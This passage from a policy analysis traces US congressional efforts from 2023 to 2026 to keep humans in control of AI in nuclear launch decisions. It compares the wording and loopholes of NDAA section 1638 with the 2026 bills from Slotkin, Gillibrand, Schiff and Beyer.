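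Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different amendment that would have required the Pentagon to follow the State Department's political declaration of February 2023. The declaration calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, so Lynch's amendment could have made the "informing" half of the 2022 pledge a legal requirement. In this respect it went further than Lieu's amendment, which covered only the launch and the choice of targets.

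On July 10, Lieu submitted a revised amendment that kept only the requirement and dropped the June version's definition. Without the definition, the secretary would not have had to show that people controlled the choice of targets and the time, location and manner of use. The secretary could instead have decided what "meaningful" meant, and the Pentagon's lawyers might well have equated it with the department's existing standard of appropriate human judgment. Lieu may have removed the definition to make the amendment acceptable to committee leaders who did not want to fix the term's meaning in law, but that is a guess.

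Members had proposed more than 1,300 amendments, and the House Rules Committee decided which could come to the floor. On July 12 it voted 9 to 4, along party lines, for a "structured rule", under which members may offer only the amendments that the committee lists. The committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 2670)* (2023) has no entry for Lieu. Lynch's only entry is on preventing suicide among service members recently discharged from health care.

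The committee did let Buck, who had cosponsored H.R. 2894, offer an amendment on the fragmented management of AI across the Defense Department. The House Armed Services Committee's bill already required a process to ensure the "responsible development and use" of AI, according to Fox News.

The House later considered more amendments under a second rule, H. Res. 583. The Congressional Record shows that this rule also allowed only amendments on a Rules Committee list. The first list alone therefore did not rule out a vote on Lieu's proposal, but there is no sign that the House held one.

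Lieu next tried the appropriations process. On September 11, 2023, he drafted an *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), the House's defense appropriations bill for fiscal year 2024. It provided that none of the funds in that act "may be used to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control". Like H.R. 2894, the amendment banned funding, but it again did not mention autonomous systems, and it did not define human control. Because the ban would have been in an appropriations act, the Pentagon would have had to report a violation under the Antideficiency Act. But the ban covered only that act's funds, so Congress would have had to renew it every year.

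### Markey's amendment and the final act

Markey stayed closer to the original bill. His office said in July 2023 that he had filed more than a dozen amendments to the Senate's defense bill, including one based on the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of the others his office described concerned disarmament, nonproliferation and cuts to spending on nuclear weapons. Kai Bird, coauthor of the J. Robert Oppenheimer biography that had just been made into a film, endorsed the AI amendment that month. Fox News called the amendment bipartisan when it reported his endorsement, but the Congressional Record (2023) lists Markey as the only sponsor of each of the six amendments he submitted on July 13.

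The Senate ordered all six amendments to "lie on the table", which leaves them available for a senator to call up later and is not a rejection. But most such amendments are never called up. Senators submitted at least 140 amendments to the defense bill on July 13 alone. To get one into the bill, a sponsor generally needs to have it included either in an agreement on which amendments will get a vote or in the managers' package, a bundle of less contentious proposals that the bill's leaders accept together.

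According to the Congressional Record, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate on July 18 that the managers' package included an AI amendment he had written with Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, which he described as an early step on AI legislation. The next day he asked the Senate to agree on a list of other amendments that senators could call up. The Record shows proposals by Patty Murray, Tim Kaine, Rand Paul and others at the top of that list. Markey's AI amendment does not appear to have received a vote.

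Congress passed the final NDAA in December 2023. *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill* (Harris, 2023) reports that the Senate approved it 87 to 13 and the House approved it 310 to 118 the next day. The act contains neither Markey's funding ban nor Lieu's requirement of meaningful human control, but it does include a provision close to Kim's proposal. Section 251 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain the reasons. It does not limit what the Pentagon can change.

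The act contains detailed instructions on nuclear forces, including a program for the sea-launched nuclear cruise missile that the Biden administration had tried to cancel. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group that favors arms reductions, the final text requires quarterly reports on the missile and a study of whether Virginia-class submarines could carry it. Congress was therefore willing to overrule the administration on nuclear weapons in the same bill that left the administration's AI pledge as policy rather than law.

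Milder versions of the proposal appeared in 2024. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2025 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2024), the House Armed Services Committee included a declaration of policy supporting a "human in the loop" in its defense bill for fiscal year 2025. In July, Markey filed an amendment to the Senate's bill with Sanders, Warren and Heinrich. The Congressional Record (2024) gives its title as "Statement of policy with respect to nuclear weapons".

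## Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025

The House committee's "human in the loop" declaration became law in December 2024 as section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, after leaders of the two armed services committees rewrote it without that phrase. The section consists of a sense of Congress and a statement of policy. Unlike the 2023 bill by Lieu and Markey, it has no funding ban, and it does not prohibit anything else.

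AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text under its official heading, "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence". The heading does not mention the section's statement of policy, which carries more weight than the sense of Congress.

### The opinions in subsection (a)

Subsection (a) lists three benefits that Congress expects from the "considered use" of AI and machine learning. These technologies could make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and help scientists model how weapons function. The modeling would support stockpile stewardship, the program that maintains nuclear warheads without explosive tests.

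For early warning, Congress refers to the security of the networks, which suggests protection against intrusion or jamming. It expressed no opinion on whether AI should judge if a detected launch is real. Planning is closer to the president's decision, because planners prepare the options he chooses from. Software that improves their work could reduce civilian deaths, as Congress hopes, but it would also influence which options reach him. Stockpile modeling is the furthest from a launch, since scientists do it long before any crisis.

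Congress also wants "particular care" taken so that AI does not increase the risk of the country's "most critical strategic assets" being compromised. In security policy, compromising a system usually means gaining hostile access to it or tampering with it. The word could also cover a malfunction, but Congress did not mention one. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the whole act in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. It praised the preparations against enemies who use AI but urged Congress to address the dangers of malfunctioning AI in the next act.

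The section uses its strongest verb, "must", in its call for care. But the call is part of a nonbinding sense of Congress, and Congress did not say which official must take that care.

### The policy in subsection (b)

In subsection (b), Congress declares as US policy that "the use of artificial intelligence efforts should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". In nonproliferation work, "safeguards" usually means International Atomic Energy Agency inspections to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Here it evidently means the measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use of US weapons, because Congress then names three things that AI should not damage.

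One item section 1638 lists is "the functionality of weapons systems", which probably covers the locks and safety devices in a weapon as well as the missile or aircraft that carries it.

Another is "the validation of communications from command authorities". Launch crews do this when they compare an Emergency Action Message with the codes in their safes. The military might weaken this check by replacing the comparison with software that only estimated whether a message was genuine. If the software accepted a false order, officers could turn their keys in good faith and launch the missiles, so a human-in-the-loop rule alone would not prevent the error.

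Congress also wants to protect "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. A positive human action is a deliberate act, such as turning a launch key, that a person must take for the decision to be carried out. Failing to object is not such an act, so the phrase rules out mere supervision more clearly than "in the loop" does.

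But the principle applies only to carrying out the president's decision. It does not cover the software that assessed the warning for him beforehand, or whether anyone checked its output. Congress also did not specify how many human actions it meant or at which steps. Turning the keys is a positive human action even if software drafted the order, sent it and checked the codes.

Congress assumed that the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A machine that launched one without a presidential decision would surely compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". But an objection would have to rest mainly on that broad phrase, because the clause on human action concerns decisions that a president has already made.

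### Legal force

A policy that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards is weaker than a rule that it "may not". An official who allowed AI to do so would break the law under the rule, but under the policy would go against what Congress wants and probably not violate any command. "Should" also leaves room for competing aims, so the Pentagon could accept some risk to a safeguard in return for faster communications and argue that it had given the policy due weight.

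The word "principle" leaves more room for exceptions. Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring a positive human action to launch, but it did not require that action for every launch. Officials could claim to uphold the principle while making an exception, for instance for an attack that had killed the national leadership.

The section does not define its main terms, including artificial intelligence, nuclear safeguards and positive human actions. It assigns no duty to the secretary of defense or the commander of STRATCOM, and it provides no penalty. It also does not require anyone to tell Congress when AI enters the launch process or to certify that AI has left the safeguards intact.

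Congress also required reports elsewhere in the same act. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the research project that runs AGORA, lists section 1066 among the act's AI provisions. That section requires the secretary of defense to report each year on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. Like Directive 3000.09, it probably does not cover software that assesses warnings or transmits launch orders. Congress also ordered annual reports for five years on how the Pentagon is implementing the recommendations of a commission on nuclear strategy (Liang 2025, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*).

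The act also contains real prohibitions on nuclear matters. According to Liang, it bars the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, from spending money to dismantle the B83-1 bomb unless the head of Strategic Command gives an assurance that there are no "gaps" in deterrence. The House's version of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* had an even firmer ban. Section 1624 prohibited the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the alert level of land-based missiles or cut their number below 400, and added that the department "may not otherwise take any action" to do so, which also covers changes that require no spending. The House could have used the same wording to forbid launches without human action, but three sections later it a made a statement of policy on keeping a human in the loop instead.

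Like any statement of policy, Section 1638 still has practical value, and it has no end date. It would not oblige the commander of STRATCOM, who calls AI "integral" to his command's mission, to change anything, but a senator could cite it when asking him how he keeps AI from weakening the safeguards.

### From the House bill to the final text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill 57 to 1, with the human-in-the-loop declaration already included as section 1627, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The vote was on the entire bill, so it shows only that almost no member saw the declaration as a reason to oppose the bill.

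The version that the House passed in June is a single sentence declaring a US policy of keeping a person "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and carrying them out. The House took this wording almost entirely from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Even this early version contained no command or funding ban, so it would have made the pledge harder to withdraw but would not have made violating it illegal.

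The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own bill on July 8, 2024. The nuclear forces part of that bill, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), has 15 sections, and none of their headings mentions AI or human control. One section calls for regular updates on the modernization of the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to the nuclear forces. Several AI provisions appear elsewhere in the bill, on subjects such as budgeting for data and biotechnology.

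Markey's July 2024 amendment had the same title as the House provision, so he was probably trying to add matching language to the Senate bill. A comparison of the bills by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) shows no Senate counterpart to section 1627, so he does not seem to have succeeded.

Negotiators therefore had only one text on the subject, which they kept but rewrote. The law firm Akin summarized the compromise in *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (Mondaq, 2024), after committee leaders released it with a joint explanatory statement. Akin reported that the negotiators had started from the House provision, added a sense of Congress and modified the statement of policy to address AI and nuclear safeguards. The firm also wrote that the section affirms the policy of keeping a human "in the loop", but that describes the House sentence better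 than the enacted one.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comparison describes the change as a substitution of "positive human actions" for "human in the loop". In fact, the negotiators changed much more:

- They dropped "informing". The House sentence would have applied to critical actions in warning and advice, where the Pentagon has the most plans for AI. The final clause on human action covers only the execution of the president's decision.
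- They dropped "all actions critical to". Under the House sentence, a person had to take part in every critical action. The final text refers to "positive human actions" without specifying where they must occur.
- They limited the policy to AI. The House sentence, like the 2022 pledge, would also have covered a launch trigger that followed fixed rules.
- They replaced a policy to "maintain" a human in the loop with a policy that AI "should not compromise" the safeguards.

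The negotiators also added protection for the validation of orders and the functioning of weapons. The 2022 pledge did not mention either by name, and keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee either. These additions make the section broader in some respects than the House sentence. But they address errors and tampering in launch systems, while the House sentence also addressed the information behind the decision to launch.

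Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, concluded that negotiators had "significantly changed" the House's proposal, which is a fair description. Neither he nor Akin gives a reason for the rewrite.

Section 1531 of the act is more relevant to how the president is informed. According to Mondaq, it requires the under secretary of defense for research and engineering to set up an initiative to make AI systems, and the information they produce, easier for people to use properly. The initiative must draw on cognitive ergonomics, the study of how design affects attention and judgment. Better displays could make an officer less likely to accept a faulty warning without question. Unlike section 1638, section 1531 creates a duty, but it covers military AI in general and sets no minimum role for a person in a nuclear decision.

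The executive branch has kept the broader commitment. In a May 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the second Trump administration said it would retain a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The administration has published no Nuclear Posture Review of its own, but this statement removes most of the doubt about whether it stands by the 2022 pledge. The president can withdraw this commitment alone, yet it covers more than the policy in section 1638, which only Congress can repeal and which does not clearly apply to informing the decision.

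### How supporters described the section

Encode, a group that advocates for AI regulation, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "helped develop key aspects of the provision" and worked with the offices of both armed services committees. It also claims to have led a coalition that included former defense officials, AI safety researchers, arms control experts and former National Security Council staff. Encode thanks Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as "congressional champions".

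This is Encode's own account, and the group does not say which parts of the provision it influenced. The House took its original sentence from the Biden administration's pledge, so outsiders had little need to draft it. They could have helped persuade the committee to include it, or suggested some of the language that negotiators added later. Encode does not describe the bargaining, but if it did shape the final wording, it may have accepted a weaker text to keep the provision in the bill.

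Encode's statement that there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems" is plausible if it means laws specifically about AI. Encode also calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Biden administration's October 2024 AI framework had already prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from critical nuclear actions, so that claim is correct only if "policy" means a statute.

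Encode describes a stronger effect than the text supports. According to the group, the measure "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making and keeps final authorization of nuclear use "firmly under human control". Congress wrote only that AI "should not" compromise certain safeguards. It mentioned human action in executing a decision, but not final authorization. Encode also claims that the policy "allows" AI in early warning and strategic communications. Subsection (a) mentions opportunities to make those networks more secure, but it states an opinion and grants no permission. The Pentagon did not need permission, because no statute had forbidden such uses.

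Other descriptions of section 1638 also went further than its text. The Center for AI Policy wrote that Congress had directed that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a standard that comes from the 2023 bill and does not appear in the section. AGORA's summary lists the section as a requirement that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that the provision requires positive human action and that Biden and Xi had agreed to the same policy in Lima. But the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Congress referred to human action after the president has decided. The provision also did not originate in Lima, since the House had passed its version about five months before the meeting.

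Such overstatement can affect later debates, because a member who believes Congress has already guaranteed human control has less reason to support a ban.

### The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026

The next act, Public Law 119-60, does not appear to have changed section 1638 or added a rule on AI in nuclear command, though the evidence is indirect. The Arms Control Association's guide includes events from May 2026, after the act became law, but cites only section 1638 as Congress's endorsement of the human-in-the-loop principle. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a selection of the main AI provisions by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also contains nothing specific to nuclear weapons. But *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) puts the total at nearly two dozen AI-related provisions, so a list of five could have left out a smaller clause on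 nuclear weapons.

Many of the provisions aim to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, according to Basumallik and colleagues, while others require the Pentagon to set standards for using it. Three of the provisions that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes could affect nuclear command, even though Congress wrote them for the whole Defense Department.

Section 1533 creates a team to set mandatory assessment requirements for the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The team must develop a standard framework, match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, and establish a process for approving uses. If the team applies these rules to NC3, a tool that helps interpret missile warnings should face one of the strictest reviews. That would be a more concrete check on the "informing" stage than anything in section 1638. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims it helped keep the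 provision in the bill during negotiations between the two chambers.

Section 1513 calls for a framework to protect military AI from theft, tampering and supply-chain weaknesses. This fits the concern in section 1638 that AI could expose strategic assets to compromise, and it gives the Pentagon a task, whereas section 1638 only urged care. However, these security measures do not determine what a military AI model is allowed to do.

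Section 1535 sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, led by the secretary of defense. Negotiators wrote the section by combining material from both chambers' bills. The committee must study how advanced AI may develop, assess its military uses and propose a strategy for adopting it. It is due to report to the congressional defense committees by the beginning of 2027. The report could address nuclear command, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's description of the section mentions no requirement to do so.

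It is less clear whether negotiators cut a nuclear AI proposal from the 2026 act, because Americans for Responsible Innovation listed only successes. In December 2024, the Center for AI Policy asked Congress to extend the policy on human control to all strategic decisions about escalating a conflict, so that AI would never decide whether to start a war. None of the five provisions does that. The center also asked for explicit standards for testing the AI that the Pentagon buys, and section 1533 partly meets that request.

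## The stand-alone military AI bills of 2026 and their nuclear clauses

Between March and July 2026, members of Congress introduced four bills that would limit the military's use of AI and could affect nuclear launch. The three Senate bills each contain a prohibition concerning nuclear weapons, whereas section 1638 is a statement of policy. The House bill covers lethal force in general. The bills followed a contract dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company, though the dispute was not about nuclear weapons.

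### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of US citizens and for autonomous lethal weapons. Axios links the tension to the Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Newsmax, citing The Hill, reported that contract talks broke down after the Pentagon insisted on keeping the right to use AI for "all lawful purposes". In March the Pentagon cut ties with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using its products.

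Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., alleging unlawful retaliation. A federal judge in California temporarily barred the Pentagon from applying the designation, but the appeals court in Washington declined to pause it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later refused to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) described the dispute as still unresolved in October. The Pentagon had meanwhile announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

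Neither of Anthropic's stated objections concerned nuclear weapons. The phrase "all lawful purposes" still matters for nuclear launch, because a supplier that accepts it gives up the right to refuse any use the law allows. The law then becomes the main outside limit on the Pentagon, and in early 2026 no statute prohibited using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. A ban would make that use unlawful, so every such contract would exclude it without the company having to negotiate.

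The four bills limit the Pentagon directly, while an early response in Congress tried to protect the companies. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from retaliating against technology firms that limit how customers use their products. It failed in March along party lines.

### A shared definition of artificial intelligence

All four bills use the definition of artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That act defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Under this definition, such systems perceive their environment, turn their perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

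The Senate sponsors' use of the term "artificial intelligence" changes the scope of their nuclear clauses. The 2023 bill by Lieu and Markey applied to an "autonomous weapons system", which probably left out software that assesses warnings or plans strikes. "Artificial intelligence" can describe software at any point in the launch process, but it may leave out a trigger that follows fixed rules, which the 2023 bill could have covered. Such a trigger fits the first part of the definition because it makes a decision of a kind, but it hardly builds models of its surroundings, which the definition also mentions.

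The Senate sponsors also chose direct prohibitions instead of the 2023 funding ban. The three nuclear clauses have no end date, and the bills don't let the president or the secretary of defense waive them.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4113 on March 17, without cosponsors. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Its other two prohibitions match Anthropic's objections. They cover monitoring and targeting people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", a standard close to the one in Directive 3000.09.

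In the fact sheet *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), Senator Slotkin's office justifies including nuclear weapons by arguing that militaries must decide which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". This argument does not depend on AI being unreliable, so it would still apply if the software improved. But the office also calls some command decisions "too risky" for machines, which is an argument about reliability.

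Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense personally waive its limit on autonomous weapons for renewable periods of up to a year. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. The waiver does not extend to the nuclear clause, so using AI to carry out a nuclear launch would remain unlawful however well the system performed.

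Senator Slotkin said in a press release that the bill ensures "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons". The clause does not mention a human. It bars the Pentagon from using AI for the launch, and current procedures then leave the task to people. In some cases this is stricter than a human-in-the-loop rule, because the Pentagon would break the law if AI helped a crew carry out a launch, even if officers turned the keys. The clause might also cover software that reroutes a launch order around jamming, though the Pentagon would probably reply that delivering an order is not part of "launching". The bill doesn't define "execution", so either reading could be right.

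The clause does not stop the military from using AI before a launch order to judge whether an attack is real, recommend a strike or choose the targets, because none of these carries out a launch. News reports obscured this limit. MeriTalk wrote that the bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI "to authorize" nuclear launches, and Newsmax referred to decisions "related to" launching nuclear weapons. An AI system that issued a launch order on its own would presumably be executing a launch, but Slotkin's text is not explicit on this point.

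The bill requires no report on compliance with the nuclear clause and sets no penalty. By contrast, the secretary would have to notify Congress within five days of waiving the limit on autonomous weapons.

Slotkin presented the bill as compatible with the Trump administration's policy. It opens with a sense of Congress that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces, and it cites the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In April, The Lobby News' *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* listed the bill as Democratic only, with no House companion. In late June, Policy Soup's *S. 4113 (119th) Legislative Design* still showed it in the Senate Armed Services Committee. Slotkin also planned to advance her proposals through the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Shortly before the committee took up the NDAA, she said she expected them to be in its base text, the draft that members start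 from. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, she described inclusion in the base text as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on June 2 with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4656. Her bill would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to carry out a nuclear launch or detonation, or for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The ban on launch and detonation uses almost the same words as Slotkin's. The ban on target selection, which revives part of the 2023 bill, would apply years before any crisis, when planners prepare the options in the president's black book.

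It is unclear whether planners could still use AI to suggest targets. Elsewhere in the bill, Gillibrand treats "target recommendation" for lethal operations as support for a targeting decision and lists it separately from the selection of nuclear targets. This suggests that recommending a target does not amount to selecting it. If so, planners could let software rank a thousand sites and choose from the top of the list, although the ranking would largely determine which sites they chose. Under a stricter interpretation, the ban would cover the ranking too, because planners would be using AI for the purpose of selecting targets.

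The bill also creates a category of "high-consequence" uses of AI. The Pentagon could put such a use into operation only after a senior official approved it in writing, and that official could not rank below an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before approval, the department would have to complete steps such as these, as appropriate to the use:

- realistic testing, including under adversarial conditions where feasible
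- a legal and policy review
- a record of the system's known limitations and failure modes
- procedures for operators to override it or shut it down
- logs that investigators can examine afterwards

The secretary would have to notify both armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category of use, or within 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances.

Gillibrand's bill lists AI for nuclear target selection and launch among the high-consequence uses that need approval before deployment, but another section bans it. The ban should prevail, because approval does not lift other prohibitions. But a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress would not require approval for something that was always illegal, so some use of AI in targeting or launch must be lawful. Deleting the item would remove that argument, though keeping it would leave the approval process in place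 if a later Congress repealed the ban.

The approval process could matter more for the rest of NC3, including early warning. Senator Gillibrand's office says that senior approval would cover AI systems for "nuclear command and control", and its *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) says simply that the secretary must designate "nuclear" uses as high-consequence applications. The bill is less definite. Its definition of a high-consequence application mentions any use "relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", but only as an example of what the secretary designates. The uses he must designate range from support for lethal targeting to certain cyber operations, but the only item that names nuclear weapons is limited to target selection, launch and detonation. He could add warning software under a residual category for systems whose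 failure could cause deaths or "strategic surprise", but he might decide not to.

If he did designate warning software, the bill would address a weakness of the 2022 pledge, which does not cover the quality of human involvement. Each approved use would need an accountable person or chain of people trained to understand how the system fails. They would also need the "practical ability" to override it and, as far as technically feasible, access to the information behind its main outputs. An officer with five seconds to approve a machine's warning would arguably lack that ability. But the requirements apply "as appropriate to the application", so the Pentagon could relax them where time was short.

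The nuclear clause in Gillibrand's bill, like the one in Slotkin's, bans only use. Her clause on autonomous weapons is broader and says the Pentagon may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" them, with certain exceptions. The Pentagon could therefore build and test AI for launching nuclear weapons unless the result also counted as an autonomous weapon system.

For autonomous weapons that fit none of the exceptions, the secretary could ask Congress for permission, which would require a joint resolution naming the system and would expire after three years. This procedure does not apply to the nuclear clause, so only an ordinary act of Congress could lift that ban. The bill protects the use of AI to defend weapons systems and military networks against cyberattack, and those networks would include the ones that carry launch orders.

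Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the bill was "ambitious" because it set out a broad framework for military AI. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined Gillibrand when she announced the bill, and that her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the Senate's NDAA. As of June 22, PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* listed no progress on the bill beyond its introduction.

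Gillibrand had proposed in her bill that companies supplying the most advanced AI models report incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours. This less contentious part of the bill has since drawn support from a Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana. On September 29 he and Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which would create a similar reporting system for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, the new bill deals with the suppliers' security and does not limit how the military uses AI.

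### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, as S. 4697 on June 8, also without cosponsors, to try to turn an existing executive rule into law. Schiff's office (2026) says he drew the bill's prohibited uses from the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The framework accompanying that memorandum included the human-in-the-loop rule for nuclear decisions.

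Schiff's version bars the use of covered AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Those include decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Of the three nuclear clauses, only his restores "informing", which negotiators cut from section 1638. It should therefore protect the human role in assessing a warning as well as in carrying out an order.

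The word "outcome" makes the ban stricter than a rule about intentions. If officers installed a program to help a warning team and it ended up replacing the team, the Pentagon would have broken the law even if nobody had intended that. But the clause would not prevent a team from approving whatever the program reported. Schiff addresses that danger only in his rules for weapons that use AI. Testing of those weapons "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation.

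Schiff also broadened the rule, perhaps by accident. The 2024 framework covered presidential decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. His bill covers "decisions by the President, including" those, so read literally it applies to every presidential decision, from a conventional air strike to a disaster declaration. The Pentagon could fairly object that this is unworkable, but a small edit would restore the original meaning.

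The exceptions near the end of the bill are a more serious problem. They exempt several kinds of system from the whole section that contains the nuclear clause, including "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which probably covers software that interprets missile warnings or routes launch orders. Another exception is for unarmed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board, which might include an early warning satellite or an aircraft that relays orders to submarines. Read literally, the exceptions would remove much of the "informing" half that Schiff had restored.

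Schiff almost certainly didn't intend this. Most of the section's other prohibitions concern surveillance and personal data, and surveillance software isn't a weapon system either, so the literal reading would leave the section with little to prohibit. The section also states that it applies to all of the department's activities, including intelligence analysis. The exception for non-weapons closely matches one in Directive 3000.09, where it makes sense because the directive is about weapons. It makes equal sense for the parts of the bill on weapon design and review. A court or a careful Pentagon lawyer would probably look for a narrower reading, but Schiff could avoid the dispute by amending the bill so that these exceptions don't cover the prohibited uses.

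Schiff's nuclear clause names no official. It applies to any AI that the Pentagon designs, buys or uses, and to AI that others develop for it or share with it. If the Pentagon shares such a system with another agency, that agency must follow the same prohibitions, so Schiff's ban could extend outside the Defense Department, unlike Slotkin's and Gillibrand's.

The act would take effect 180 days after it became law. The secretary would then have another 180 days to review weapon systems already in use that rely on AI for targeting or other decisions about force. He would have to stop using any that he could not certify as compliant. But the bill also requires regular reports explaining why noncompliant systems remain in service, which suggests that Schiff expected some to stay. The reports could make violations easier to tolerate, though they are not a waiver.

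Schiff's whistleblower provision may do more to enforce the nuclear clause. The secretary would have to update protections so that people who build or operate AI for national security systems could confidentially report violations of the act. An insider's report might be the only way an oversight official would learn that a program had replaced a warning team.

Schiff was already planning the bill in March, when his office was consulting industry leaders and considering whether to try to add it to the NDAA, according to Newsmax. PolicyRisk's *HALO Act of 2026* listed the bill as introduced, with no further action, as of June 19.

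### The House bill on autonomous weapons

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only one of the four bills with a Republican sponsor, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Don Beyer, a lead sponsor of the 2023 nuclear bill, wrote it with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The House record lists Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, as a further sponsor. The bill, H.R. 9729, was introduced on July 16 and referred to the House Armed Services Committee.

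Beyer's bill would add a permanent section to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. Under that section, the secretary of defense would have to require that any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" be subject to "human command responsibility". A nuclear strike is a use of force, so the rule would apply if the launch involved such a system. But Beyer did not define "artificial intelligence-enabled system". The term might cover only weapons that contain AI, or also command networks that use AI to route orders.

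For intentionally lethal uses, the secretary would have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Any one of these would be enough. Oversight could mean only supervision, so the Pentagon could argue that a missile set to launch unless an officer intervened would comply. The 2022 pledge would rule out such a launch. The bill therefore sets a lower standard for nuclear weapons than the policy the administration reaffirmed in May.

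A more demanding temporary rule would require commanders or operators, for five years after the bill became law, to check each target against a second source or against data that did not come exclusively from AI. This would guard against a faulty target list. But the rule does not require a second source for reports of an attack, and a false report is the greater danger in a nuclear crisis.

The bill exempts missile defense and other systems designed to intercept incoming weapons, but the exemption would not cover nuclear retaliation, because retaliatory missiles are not interceptors. The bill has no waiver, and it leaves Directive 3000.09 in place. Within a year, the secretary would have to report how much the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, and critics could use that report as evidence for repeal.

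Some supporters saw a connection to nuclear weapons anyway. In a press release from Representative Jacobs's office, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), John Tierney, a former congressman who heads the arms control group Council for a Livable World, said that the bill offered a remedy for the dangers of autonomous weapons, "particularly weapons of mass destruction". Beyer warned that nobody could hold machines accountable for "catastrophic escalation". Neither phrase appears in the bill, and a court or a Pentagon lawyer would give a press release little weight against the text.

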